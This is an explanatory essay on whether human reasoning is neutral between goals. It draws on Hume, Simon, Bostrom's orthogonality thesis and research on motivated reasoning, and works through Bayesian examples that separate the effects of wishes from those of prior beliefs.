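# Motivated reasoning, the argumentative theory of reason, and whether human intellect is neutral between goals

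## What would it mean for human reason to be neutral between goals?

Goal-neutrality is the claim that the same capacity for reasoning can serve whatever goal a person gives it. On this view, a burglar and a locksmith use the same reasoning ability to think about a lock and differ only in their goals. The idea is old in philosophy and close to the standard economic theory of choice, and writers on artificial intelligence have extended it to minds in general.

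Two bodies of work in psychology count against the view that human reason is neutral between goals. Psychologists who study motivated reasoning argue that people's wish for a particular conclusion affects how they reason about whether it is true. In their argumentative theory, the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber hold that the main function of reasoning is to produce and evaluate arguments in communication. How strongly either counts against the neutral view depends on what that view claims, and its defenders have not all claimed the same thing.

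### Reason as an instrument

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the best-known statement of this picture in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He argued that reason alone can never move anyone to act, and that it can never oppose a passion (his word for desires, aversions and emotions) in determining what we do.

Hume gave reason two jobs: tracing abstract relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and discovering causes and effects. He argued that neither can motivate anyone by itself. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. Likewise, knowing that one thing causes another motivates a person only if he already cares about one of them. Someone who expects pleasure from a thing is drawn to it, and then to whatever would bring it about, which he uses reasoning to discover. The impulse,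 Hume wrote, "arises not from reason, but is only directed by it". He also argued that reason cannot block an impulse, because only a contrary impulse can do that and reason cannot produce one. These arguments led to his famous claim that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

Hume held that no desire is unreasonable in itself, because a passion does not represent anything and so cannot be false. He thought people could call a passion unreasonable only when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when the person acting on it chooses means that will not achieve the end. Otherwise, he argued, it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger, or even to prefer what one admits is the lesser good.

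Hume held that when a person sees that the belief behind a desire is false, the desire ends without resistance. If someone longs for a fruit because he thinks it is delicious, the longing stops once he is convinced that he was mistaken. This argument leaves out the possibility that the longing influences his belief about the taste. Hume did notice that people mistake calm desires, such as benevolence or the love of life, for reason because these desires produce so little sensation. If he was right, a person's feeling of thinking coolly is poor evidence that no desire is influencing their thinking.

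Almost two and a half centuries later, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon (1983) reached much the same position through logic in *Reason in Human Affairs*. He began from the principle that there are no conclusions without premises. Reasoning uses rules to draw conclusions from premises, but it generates neither the first premises nor the rules. A conclusion about what someone ought to do needs an "ought" among its premises. Spender (2024), in *Simon and Knight*, quotes a passage that describes the necessary inputs as a set of "should's", the values to achieve, and a set of "is's", the facts of the world in which the person acts. Simon likened reason to a hired gun, available for whatever goals people have, good or bad.

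Simon's example is Hitler's *Mein Kampf*, which he recommended reading as if preparing for a debate. Most readers will reject Hitler's "facts" about the causes of Germany's economic troubles, but Simon argued that if those claims are granted, much of the Nazi programme is fairly consistent with the goals of German security and welfare. Readers can then still reject Hitler's values, above all the line between an "us" whose welfare counts and a "them" to whom anything may be done. Simon judged the book's reasoning to be no better or worse than that of most writing meant to persuade. He concluded that the main defence against Nazism was contrary beliefs about the facts and contrary values, not reason.

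Simon thought goals could still be discussed, because most of the goals people name are means to other goals. It is often sensible, for example, to advise a student to borrow to finish a degree, even though "Live within your income" looks indisputable. He also thought that people reason less coolly about some things than others. He observed that they forget to scrutinise premises and inferences precisely when a writer's passion matches their own, as Hitler's did for many of his German readers. Simon was one of the clearest advocates of the view that reason is a hired gun, but here he came close to admitting that it is not always neutral between goals.

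There is an exact version of the separation between values and facts in the theory of subjective expected utility, which Simon described at length. The theory gives a person a utility function $u$, which attaches a number to every possible future $s$ according to how much the person wants it; a set of available strategies $a$; and a probability $p(s\mid a)$ for each future under each strategy. The person picks the strategy with the highest expected utility:

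$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{s}p(s\mid a)\,u(s)$$

The goal enters only through $u$, and the person's view of the world only through $p$. As Simon pointed out, the theory doesn't specify where $u$ comes from. The procedure stays the same if $u$ changes.

Simon admired this theory but thought no human being could ever apply it, because nobody surveys all possible futures or has one consistent ranking of them. He described bounded rationality instead, in which people attend to one or a few problems at a time, think up some alternatives and gather some facts. Someone buying a car thinks about cars, and forgets for the moment how much she enjoys giving dinner parties. Her choice may even depend on which option comes up first. These limits don't make her reasoning favor some goals over others, though, because a reasoner with a small memory could be equally limited whatever goal it was working on.

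### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned the instrumental view into a claim about possible minds, chiefly artificial ones. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He pictured intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph on which each point represents a possible agent. For example, an extremely intelligent agent might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and much of the thesis's plausibility comes from that definition.

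An obvious objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would see what is worth doing and then want to do it. The objection fails if Hume was right that beliefs alone cannot motivate, but Bostrom did not want to depend on Hume. He replied that even if some beliefs can motivate on their own, an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override them, or might become arbitrarily intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. He also borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this indifference irrational. Bostrom took no position on that and argued only that such a man could be an excellent planner.

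Bostrom qualified the thesis only modestly. A very unintelligent system may be unable to hold very complex goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and Bostrom expressly did not claim that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent system any goal one liked.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis does not settle whether human reason is neutral between goals. He placed all human minds in a small cluster within the space of possible minds, so the thesis could be true of that space even if every living person's reasoning were strongly biased toward some goals. The thesis also covers agents that only ever have one final goal, such as counting grains of sand, whereas goal-neutrality concerns a single reasoner who pursues unrelated goals at different times.

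### General-purpose search

The AI researcher John Wentworth, who posts as johnswentworth (2022), starts from that ability in *What's General-Purpose Search*. His example is Benito, who works on the web forum where the post appeared. Over a couple of years, Benito had to build a prototype of an office, find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, set moderation policies, deal with neighbours complaining about a party, and come up with April Fools' jokes. Most of these tasks came up only once, so he can hardly have had a specialised skill for each. People take on nearly arbitrary jobs and work out how to do them, which Wentworth attributes to some general capacity for solving problems.

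He is interested in the planning part of that capacity. He defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. Such a process is retargetable, meaning that one can get a plan for something else by changing only the goal it is given.

He found that many readers imagine search as "babble and prune", where the mind generates complete plans and discards the bad ones. He thinks people mostly do something else, and illustrates this with a trip to the grocery store.

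The shopper knows of a dozen stores in different places, so there will probably be one near wherever she is, and she can choose the location later. Her calendar is tight, so she looks for an open time first. Then she remembers that frozen food has to go straight into the freezer, so she needs a time when she will be going home afterwards, probably towards the end of the day. Last, she chooses a store near where she will be. She uses each constraint to rule out many plans at once instead of comparing whole plans. She deals with the tightest constraints first and leaves out details such as the exact route or the space in the car.

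Finding an open slot in the calendar is itself a small search problem. Similarly, someone planning a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle might look for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, which is the same kind of problem with a different destination. A search process that can accept new goals can therefore work on its own subproblems. johnswentworth expects both evolution and machine training to favour this kind of retargetable search because one general process, used repeatedly, is more compact than a separate procedure for each goal.

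Efficient search needs rules of thumb, but rules of thumb are specialised. "Head in the direction of the destination" helps on a road trip but not in moderating an online debate. If every new goal required new rules, reasoning would only seem general. Part of his answer to this problem is that people have a general way of making rules of thumb. They ignore most of the constraints, solve the easier problem that is left, and use its solution as a guide to the full one. The shopper does this when she begins by considering only time.

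The rest of his answer is that rules of thumb depend on the environment much more than on the goal. For someone with little free time, "find the slot first" is good advice for meetings, workouts, holidays and groceries. It would be poor advice for someone with empty days, whatever that person was planning. This is because an environment has stable constraints (hours in the day, money, the law, how much one person can carry) that limit whatever one is trying to do in it. Simon similarly explained that limited minds get by because the world mostly breaks up into nearly separate problems, each dominated by a few considerations.

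Oliver Sourbut, a reader of the post, objected that the definition would include the standard matrix calculation that fits a line to data, since that too takes a problem and returns a solution. He would keep the word "search" for processes that weigh proposals. Another reader, Leon Lang, doubted that babbling had gone away, because something still has to come up with candidates that meet a constraint, and chess players sometimes just try out moves. The reply was that trying things at random is fine once the problem is small, and that most of the work is in making it small. Sourbut's objection also limits what we can infer about people. The definition specifies only what goes in and what comes out, so Benito's record is evidence that people can do the job, but rather little evidence of how they do it.

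johnswentworth is also explicit about what he leaves out. General problem-solving includes gathering information, building a model of the world, updating the model, and carrying the plan out, and his account covers only the search for a plan. The shopper's reasoning takes for granted that she reads her calendar correctly. It is easy to imagine a person who plans impeccably on the basis of a model of the world that her wishes have distorted, and nothing in the account of search would rule her out.

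### Aim, belief and skill

So the neutral picture contains several claims, and some may be true even if others are false. We can divide goal-neutrality into neutrality of aim, belief and skill, though none of the writers above uses this division.

Neutrality of aim means that a person can take up any goal from a wide range, so many different functions can take the place of $u$ in the formula above. Neutrality of belief means that what the reasoner takes to be true does not depend on what she wants, so changing $u$ leaves $p$ unchanged. Neutrality of skill means that the reasoner works about as well for one goal or conclusion as for another of equal difficulty, so her plans fall about as far short of the best available plan for every $u$. The comparison has to be between goals or conclusions of equal difficulty because anyone would find it harder to argue well for a flat earth than for a round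 one, and that is not a sign of bias.

Each can fail while the others hold.

- **Aim.** A friend asks a keen chess player to throw the last game of a club tournament so that he can take the prize. She has no illusions about the position, and if it were a puzzle in a magazine she would find the losing moves as fast as the winning ones. But she cannot make losing her aim. At the board she keeps playing to win.
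- **Belief.** A man thinking of moving has to estimate what his house will fetch. He looks at recent sales in the street and settles on a high figure; had he been the buyer, he would have drawn a lower one from the same list. He then plans the move as competently as he plans everything else, around a sum that he will not get.
- **Skill.** An office manager has to write up the case for moving to a new building and the case against. She takes on both tasks willingly, and she and her colleagues agree about the rents and the floor space. The case for moving comes out rich and the case against comes out thin, though a colleague with the same file finds as much to say on either side.

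A person's wants may properly decide which questions they ask. Someone who wants to go to Paris looks up trains to Paris, which is what Hume had in mind when he described a passion setting reason to look for causes. Beliefs stop being neutral only when wants also affect the answers. This can be hard to judge in practice, because someone who asks a fair question but stops looking as soon as the evidence is agreeable still ends up with a slanted answer.

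Benito's jobs are good evidence for neutrality of aim, at least for goals that serve some further purpose. He may not have cared about housing 13 people for its own sake, since it was his job. His jobs are no evidence for neutrality of belief and only weak evidence for neutrality of skill, because nobody measured how well he did at each task against a standard of equal difficulty.

Psychologists who study motivated reasoning also distinguish two kinds of goal about the conclusion itself. An accuracy goal is the wish to reach the correct conclusion, whatever it is, and a directional goal is the wish to reach a particular one. Someone reading about a worrying symptom usually has both, since she wants to know what is wrong and wants it to be nothing. A barrister building a case for her client does not necessarily have a directional goal in this sense, because she wants to persuade the jury and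 need not change her own opinion of the client. The house-seller does have one, because he wants to persuade himself.

Motivated reasoning mainly threatens neutrality of belief. On the leading account, directional goals influence which memories and rules of inference people bring to a question. If that is right, $u$ affects $p$, and Hume's fruit-lover may go on thinking the fruit delicious because he longs for it. The argumentative theory mainly threatens neutrality of skill. If reasoning is chiefly for producing arguments and evaluating other people's, we would expect people to find reasons for their own side more easily than reasons against it, and to reason worse when they inquire alone than when they argue with others. Neither bears directly on neutrality of aim, since the man with the overpriced house can still take on a new goal tomorrow and plan for it well.

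## How do wishes change the way people reason?

A man who overprices his house does not feel that he is making the figure up, and he could defend it to a neighbour. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the social psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) tried to explain how a wish can lead someone to a conclusion while he still feels that he is following the evidence. Psychologists still mostly start from her account.

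### Kunda's account

Kunda used "motivation" to mean any wish or preference about the outcome of reasoning, and she thought that wishes work through ordinary thinking. When people make a judgement, they don't recall everything they know that bears on it. They search their memory for some relevant beliefs and some rules for handling evidence, such as "large samples are more reliable than small ones", and reason from those. Kunda argued that goals influence which beliefs and rules they find. People with an accuracy goal tend to use the ones that seem most appropriate to the problem, while people with a directional goal tend to use the ones that seem most likely to lead to the conclusion they want.

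People who want to believe something may combine what they remember into new beliefs that support it. For example, students who want to believe they will succeed academically may remember more of their past successes than their failures, and then work out a theory of why their kind of personality suits academic work. The memories can all be accurate, because the bias comes from which ones the students think of.

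Kunda also argued that this process has a limit, because people try to be rational and look for a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. If they cannot construct one, they give up the conclusion they wanted and often have to accept one they dislike.

Kunda described the result of motivated reasoning as an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase she borrowed from the psychologists Tom Pyszczynski and Jeff Greenberg. People do look for reasons, and would not hold the belief without them. But they do not realise that their goal steered the search, that they consulted only part of what they know, or that they would probably have thought of different things if they had wished for something else. Kunda added that people "might even be capable of justifying opposite conclusions on different occasions".

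Suppose a woman remembers thirty evenings out, twenty on which she was talkative and ten on which she was quiet. A fair sample of six would contain four talkative evenings and two quiet ones. If she hopes to find that she is an introvert, she might recall three of each and decide that she is somewhere in the middle. If she hopes to find that she is an extravert, she might recall six talkative evenings. Her memories would be real in both cases. But she would have to search very selectively to conclude that she is a recluse, because she remembers so many talkative evenings.

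Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong (1990) found this pattern of limited bias. They led some extraverts and some introverts to believe that extraversion was beneficial, and others that introversion was. Both groups rated themselves as more extraverted when they believed that extraversion was the better trait, but in every condition the extraverts still rated themselves as considerably more extraverted than the introverts did. Kunda inferred that people must have consulted some of what they knew about themselves, or the bias would have had no limit, but not all of it, or there would have been no bias. She granted that in some experiments the limit might instead have come from people compromising between a new attitude that they wanted and an old one that they wanted to keep.

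Her remark about opposite conclusions goes a little beyond this evidence. The experimenters gave different wishes to different people and compared the groups. It is reasonable to infer that any of these people would have leaned the other way in the other group, but the experimenters did not observe the same person justifying both conclusions.

Kunda thought that wishes affect the choice of rules in the same way, and one of her examples is a puzzle about a hit-and-run accident. A witness says that the car was a green cab. People learn how often the witness is right about colours and what share of the city's cabs are green, and they usually ignore the share. This can be a large mistake. If the witness is right 80% of the time and 15% of the cabs are green, the probability that the cab was green is

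$$\frac{0.15\times 0.8}{0.15\times 0.8+0.85\times 0.2}\approx 0.41$$

which is about half of what people say if they go by the witness alone. Ginossar and Trope (1987) asked some people to answer as though they were the lawyer for the green cab company. These people did use the share of green cabs, and they gave much lower estimates when the share was low.

So people knew the rule, or could find it, when it helped their side. Kunda pointed out that playing a lawyer may instead have led them to the rule by making them think harder in general. Lawyers also don't have to believe their own case, so the experiment is better evidence of how people find arguments for a side than of how they form beliefs.

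### Where a wish can act

*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) reviews how wishes can affect reasoning when people choose new information, retrieve information from memory, and evaluate what they have. Wishes can also affect how long people keep reasoning, which the review treats as part of evaluation.

In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge gave people arguments about gun control and affirmative action, and let them choose which sources' arguments to read. People tended to choose sources on their own side. Taber and Lodge thought that scientists similarly accept results that confirm their hypothesis more or less at face value, but respond to contrary results by looking for flaws in the study, recoding the variables, and rethinking the hypothesis only if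 all of that fails.

Hutmacher and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) by Hart and others (2009), which found that people generally prefer information that agrees with their views, though the size of the preference varied a lot between studies. The variation is hard to interpret because people with a strong wish sometimes have a reason to read the other side. They may want to know what opponents think or to prepare a reply. Someone who reads only newspapers they agree with and someone who reads opposing ones to collect their mistakes could both be engaged in motivated reasoning.

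Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong tested recall in two further experiments, again leading people to regard either introversion or extraversion as desirable. In one, they asked for memories that showed where the person stood between the two traits. People who had come to see introversion as desirable were more likely to produce an introverted memory first, and they produced more introverted memories overall. In the other, the researchers timed people's recall, and the same wish made people faster to come up with introverted memories and slower to come up with extraverted ones. The times matter because people might list flattering memories just to impress the experimenter, and speed is harder to fake.

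Later evidence of biased recall is weaker than these experiments would lead one to expect. Hutmacher and colleagues report a meta-analysis by Eagly and others (1999) in which people better remembered information that fitted their preferences, but the effect was small and again varied a lot. A person who likes a politician may want to forget his scandal, or may remember it well because she has had to explain it away so often. The small effect weakens Kunda's account somewhat, since she relied heavily on a biased search of memory. It does less damage to her claims about rules of inference, and the effect could still be larger for memories about oneself.

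People evaluate research differently when they have a stake in its results. In a 1987 study, Kunda gave men and women an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. A prior belief that caffeine is safe doesn't seem to explain this, because male heavy and light consumers presumably had the same beliefs as their female counterparts but did not differ in this way. The women also differed only when the article described the health risks as serious, which gave heavy consumers more to lose if it was true.

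Sherman and Kunda (1989) studied how people reject unwelcome findings. Participants read a detailed description of a study in which caffeine either sped up or slowed down the progress of a serious disease. The first result was unwelcome to heavy caffeine consumers, and the second to light consumers. People who read the unwelcome result were less persuaded. They listed fewer methodological strengths when asked, and they rated the study's methods as less sound, including its sampling and the validity of its self-reports. They still distinguished the stronger parts of the method from the weaker ones, as everyone else did, but gave the strong parts less credit.

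The best-known experiments on when people stop gathering evidence are by the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992). In one of them, people judged a student's intelligence from cards that contained unflattering information about him. They turned the cards over one at a time and could stop whenever they had made up their minds. According to the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, quoted on the website Decision Science News, people who liked the student kept turning over cards in the hope of finding something nice to say, while people who disliked him turned over a few and gave up.

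Ditto and Lopez also gave students a fake saliva test for an invented enzyme deficiency. Students put saliva on a paper strip that never changed colour. The researchers had told some students that a change would mean good health and others that it would mean a deficiency, so the unchanged strip was bad news for the first group and good news for the second. The students with bad news took longer to decide the test was finished and were more likely to test themselves again. They also listed more irregularities in their recent lives that might have affected the result, and rated the test as less accurate.

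A person's rule for when to stop gathering evidence can bias her conclusions even if she weighs every item fairly, and checking how she weighed each one would not reveal the bias. Suppose each new item is as likely to favour the answer she wants as to oppose it. If she always looks at three items and goes with the majority, she gets the answer she wants half the time. If she stops as soon as the favourable items are ahead, and otherwise gives up after three, she gets it five times in eight. If she allows herself up to five items under the same rule, she gets it eleven times in sixteen.

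Ditto thinks that wishes mainly change how much people think, so that they accept good news quickly and examine bad news closely. Kunda put more weight on wishes changing which beliefs and rules people use when they reason. Hutmacher and colleagues think that both views may be true, but they say that psychologists do not yet have good methods for separating them.

The medical test has a problem that Kunda had already raised about earlier experiments with the same invented deficiency. College students tend to assume they are healthier than average. If a test contradicts what someone has good reason to believe about her health, it makes sense to doubt the test and repeat it. The students who got bad news may therefore have been acting on a wish, an expectation, or both.

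### Motive or expectation?

Before 1990, psychologists had long argued about whether wishes change the way people reason. Early researchers assumed that people believe what they want to believe because they want to. Critics including Miller and Ross (1975) and Nisbett and Ross (1980) replied that every supposed demonstration had another explanation. People might draw flattering conclusions because those conclusions looked more plausible given what they already believed. Kassarjian and Cohen (1965) had found that smokers were less persuaded than non-smokers by the US Surgeon General's report on the dangers of smoking, but the smokers may have thought smoking less dangerous before they saw the report. Some theorists concluded that the dispute could not be resolved, since either side could explain any experiment.

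Part of Kunda's case that wishes affect reasoning came from research on cognitive dissonance. In Leon Festinger's theory, people feel discomfort when their beliefs and actions clash, and they change a belief to relieve it. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) got people to tell someone else that a boring task was very enjoyable. Afterwards these people rated the task at 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5, against a typical rating of −0.45. The wish had limits here too, since 1.35 is far short of "very enjoyable". The psychologist Daryl Bem explained such results without any motive. He argued that people often work out their own attitudes by looking at their behaviour, as an onlooker would, so someone who hears himself praising a task may conclude that he quite liked it.

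Bem's explanation alone doesn't account for the effect of agitation on attitude change. Cooper, Zanna and Taves (1978) found that people who had taken a tranquilliser did not change their attitudes. Zanna and Cooper (1974) found that people changed their attitudes less when they could blame their agitation on something else. Kunda took this as good evidence that people were changing their attitudes to get rid of an unpleasant feeling.

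She also relied on experiments that assigned the wish at random. Klein and Kunda (1989) told people that they would play a history trivia game with a man, as either his partner or his opponent. Everyone then saw him get a perfect score on some sample questions. The future partners rated him better at history than the future opponents did. The opponents also thought that luck played a larger part in the game and that the average student was better at it, which made his score less impressive, but they still rated him above average. Because the roles were assigned at random, the two groups should have started with the same beliefs, and a person's role was no evidence of how much history the man knew.

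The critics had argued that ordinary cognitive processes were enough to explain the results, with no need to assume a motive. Kunda replied that once there was independent evidence for a motive, the motivational explanation was simpler, because one motive could explain many results while the critics needed a separate assumption about prior beliefs for each experiment.

But she left open how much the motive itself affects reasoning. She suggested that a wish might only lead people to ask themselves one question rather than another, such as "Am I extraverted?" instead of "Am I introverted?" People usually test an idea by looking for cases that fit it, even when they don't care about the answer. Snyder and Cantor (1979) had people read a detailed account of a woman's behaviour and, days later, judge whether she suited a job, which was one for an extravert in some cases and for an introvert in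 others. Each group tended to report facts that fitted the job it was considering, and judged her more suitable for that job than the other group did. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found that people stay just as confident in an answer when they have to give reasons for it, but lose confidence when they have to give reasons against it. The same habit would explain this, since most people have apparently thought of the supporting reasons already.

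Kunda admitted that all of her examples could have come about in this way. A wish might also do more, for instance by making people try one question after another ("Is the method faulty?", "Is the researcher incompetent?") until one gives the answer they want. She did not think anyone could yet tell from the evidence whether wishes do more.

If people search mainly for cases that fit the question they are asking, their choice of question biases the answer. A person could therefore follow Hume's division of labour exactly, letting desire choose the question and reason answer it, and still end up believing what she hoped to believe.

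### What sets it off

Kunda thought that any wish about the outcome could bias reasoning. Others have argued that the wish has to involve a person's identity or self-concept (how she sees herself). Hutmacher and colleagues discuss this using the example of a coffee drinker who hears that coffee is unhealthy. She may doubt the claim simply because she enjoys coffee and does not want to give it up. Carpenter (2019) instead argues that she resists it because being a coffee drinker is part of how she sees herself, and that more specific goals matter only to the extent that they connect to the self.

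The claim that motivated reasoning requires relevance to identity is difficult to test if being a coffee drinker counts as an identity, because it is then hard to think of a wish that would not connect to one. It is easier to test whether bias is stronger when a belief is more central to a person's self-concept. Hutmacher and colleagues think relevance to identity is a sensible main predictor of how strong motivated reasoning will be, but they leave open whether it is always necessary.

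A few experiments suggest that wishes can affect people's predictions even when their identity does not seem to be at stake. Marks (1951) had children guess whether they would draw a picture card from a mixed pack. The children knew how many pictures were in the pack, but more of them expected a picture when pictures won a point than when pictures lost one. They may, however, have been expressing hope more than a belief about the odds.

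Sanitioso and Kunda (1991) studied how the wish to avoid work affects reasoning. They asked people how many athletic competitions they would need to watch before they could predict the season's final ranking. Only people who expected watching to take a lot of effort used the principle that several competitions predict the ranking much better than one. If predictions improve that quickly, watching a few competitions is enough.

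Hutmacher and colleagues add that cognitive scientists, including Palminteri, have found similar biases in simple learning tasks that have nothing to do with the self. Palminteri and Lebreton (2022) say that nobody knows whether these biases share a mechanism with the ones in everyday reasoning.

Researchers usually strengthen directional goals through identity. Hutmacher, Altenmüller and Winter (2025), in *Cure or curse?*, describe the common methods. Participants may write about their group's values or its differences from another group, or researchers may threaten the group's standing so that members feel a need to defend it. Researchers can use these methods to test whether identity makes motivated reasoning stronger, but not to show that motivated reasoning requires it.

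People also need suitable information to reason their way to the conclusion they want. Berscheid and colleagues (1976) had people watch a recorded discussion among three people, one of whom they expected to date. The viewers liked their expected date better than the other two and rated his or her personality more favourably. Omoto and Borgida (1988) had men read about a woman whom they expected either to date or to meet only briefly, but told them little beyond her preferences in things like food and colours. The men who expected a date paid more attention to this information but did not find her any more likeable. Kunda's explanation is that the men could not build a case for liking her from details such as her favourite foods.

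Reality also limits how far wishes can shape beliefs. Redlawsk and colleagues (2010) argue that people who meet enough evidence against a view they like reach a tipping point and change their minds. Carpenter holds that people give in to a wish only as far as everyday life allows. A runner's belief in her own talent may keep her training, but she gains little from believing she is a champion if the next race will prove her wrong.

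Psychologists have had less success in identifying who is most prone to motivated reasoning. Altenmüller and Poppe (2024), in *Who is at risk of bias?*, studied people who read research findings that agreed or clashed with their attitudes. They expected readers who were prone to believe in conspiracies, or especially afraid of being taken advantage of, to show more bias in how much they trusted the researchers and their findings. In two studies with hypotheses registered in advance, they found no reliable differences of this kind.

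### People who approve of biased belief

The illusion of objectivity makes sense only if people want to be objective, since otherwise they would have no need to hide the influence of their goals from themselves. Most psychologists have assumed that people do want to be objective and fail without noticing.

Cusimano and Lombrozo (2021), in *Reconciling scientific and commonsense values to improve reasoning*, dispute this assumption. They review studies in which people said what someone else ought to believe. In one, participants read about a person whose spouse is terminally ill. The doctor has said the chance of recovery is low, but staying optimistic will make the spouse's remaining months better. Participants said this person ought to be more optimistic than the evidence warranted. In another study, people thought that someone deciding whether to open a small business should judge the chance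 of success accurately, but that someone who has already opened one should be overconfident.

The strongest example concerns a newly married man. Most participants agreed that his evidence pointed towards divorce and that he had an obligation to stay optimistic about the marriage. Some then read that he put the chance of divorce at 0%, and others that he put it at 70%, in line with the evidence. Participants judged the 0% belief to be morally better and better justified than the 70% belief, and even agreed more strongly that he had enough evidence for it.

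People in these studies were judging someone else's beliefs, and a person might recommend loyalty to a groom and still try to be accurate about her own affairs. In the doctoral thesis *Believe What You Will*, Jettinghoff (2025) asked people about their own standards and then looked at how they reasoned. Many approved of letting social and emotional goals guide their factual beliefs alongside accuracy, and approval was especially common for moral goals. People who approved of social and emotional bias showed a self-serving bias, while those who disapproved did not. Jettinghoff concludes that motivated reasoning does not require self-deception.

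This is a correlation, and people who approve of bias may differ from others in many ways. Some may have noticed their own bias first and adjusted their standards to match. Jettinghoff also found that people who said they valued unbiased reasoning were still inclined to count an anecdote as evidence when it served a moral aim. This fits Kunda's account quite well, since these people wanted to be objective and apparently thought they were.

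The judgements about the groom are harder to classify. People became more willing to say that he had enough evidence for his belief, when they could have said that his evidence was poor but that love justified ignoring it. They seem to have approved of the belief first and then judged the evidence more generously, which is close to what Kunda thought people do with beliefs they want for themselves.

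## How can the effect of a wish be told apart from that of a prior belief?

A person's wishes and prior beliefs usually favor the same conclusion, as they may have for the smokers who doubted the US Surgeon General's report. Hutmacher and colleagues quote a 2025 review in which Peter Ditto and others describe the two as deeply entangled in politics, because news that suits a party's supporters usually also fits what they believe.

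People with different utilities $u$ nearly always have different probabilities $p$ as well, but their beliefs fail to be neutral only if $u$ affects $p$. So it isn't enough to show that supporters and opponents of a policy read the same evidence differently, because people who merely started from different beliefs might do that too.

### The death penalty experiment

Much of the dispute goes back to an experiment in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979). The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with strong, consistent views on capital punishment, half in favour and half against. Every student read about two studies the researchers had invented, one finding that capital punishment deters murder and the other that it does not. One study used figures over time and the other compared states. The researchers varied which method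 went with which finding, so a general preference for one method could not explain the results.

The students first saw a card with only a study's result and rated, on a scale from −8 to 8, how far it had changed their minds. Then they read about the study's method, criticisms of it, and replies to those criticisms. They rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was, wrote an essay explaining their answers, and rated the change in their views again. They then went through the same steps with the study with the opposite result.

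| Average rating (−8 to 8) | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How well done: study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| How well done: study finding no deterrence | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| How convincing: study finding deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing: study finding no deterrence | −1.8 | 0.1 |
| Change in view of capital punishment after both | 1.5 | −1.7 |

Both sides had read the same mixed evidence, and both reported that it had strengthened their original view. Lord and colleagues called the lopsided ratings "biased assimilation" and the growing disagreement "attitude polarization". They thought that people with strong opinions accept findings that support their view at face value and examine contradictory ones critically.

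In the students' earlier ratings, made when they had seen only the result cards, both sides moved towards the evidence. Supporters moved 0.7 points against capital punishment after the study that found no deterrence, and opponents moved 0.4 points in favour after the study that found it. After reading the methods and criticisms, supporters reported that the same study had moved them 0.7 points in favour, and opponents reported that theirs had moved them 0.9 points against. They apparently needed material for an argument before they could resist the evidence, as we would expect if Kunda was right that people must build a case for the conclusion they want.

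The polarization is the weaker of the two findings. The students estimated how much their own views had changed, and people may say that a study strengthened their view when they mean that they still hold it. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four similar studies and found substantial biased assimilation. On capital punishment, they found polarization in the changes people reported, but not when they compared people's attitudes before and after. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), Kuhn and Lao found that some people move from a moderate position to a more extreme one after reading mixed evidence, but not often. Others who look polarized had no real position at first and only worked one out during the experiment.

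### The same ratings without a wish

The lopsided ratings have held up much better, but a reasoner with no wishes at all could produce them. Bayes' rule shows how. It gives the probability that a rational person should assign to a hypothesis $H$ after observing some data $D$:

$$P(H\mid D)=\frac{P(D\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(D\mid H)\,P(H)+P(D\mid \text{not }H)\,P(\text{not }H)}$$

Suppose two people read a study that concludes claim X is false. Before seeing the result, both thought the study was equally likely to be reliable, in which case it gives the right answer 90% of the time, or worthless, in which case its result is a coin flip. They differed only in how likely they thought X was. The believer gave it a probability of 80%, and the doubter gave it 20%.

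The believer asks how likely this result would be if the study were reliable. There are two ways to get it. X could be true and the study wrong, with probability $0.8\times 0.1=0.08$, or X could be false and the study right, with probability $0.2\times 0.9=0.18$. That makes 0.26 in all. If the study is worthless, the probability of the result is 0.5. Since the believer began by thinking both kinds of study equally likely, the probability that this one is reliable is now

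$$\frac{0.26\times 0.5}{0.26\times 0.5+0.5\times 0.5}\approx 0.34$$

For the doubter, a reliable study would give this result with probability $0.2\times 0.1+0.8\times 0.9=0.74$, and the same calculation gives

$$\frac{0.74\times 0.5}{0.74\times 0.5+0.5\times 0.5}\approx 0.60$$

Two people read the same study with the same initial opinion of it, but afterwards one gives it a 34% chance of being reliable and the other 60%. Neither cares whether X is true. The one who believes X trusts the study less because a study is more likely to be bad if its answer is probably wrong, much as anyone would doubt a thermometer that showed −10°C in a warm room.

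Both readers also become less confident in X. Averaged over the two kinds of study, the result has a probability of 0.3 if X is true and 0.7 if it is false. The believer's confidence therefore drops from 80% to 63%, and the doubter's from 20% to 10%. They move in the same direction, as the Stanford students did after seeing only the result cards.

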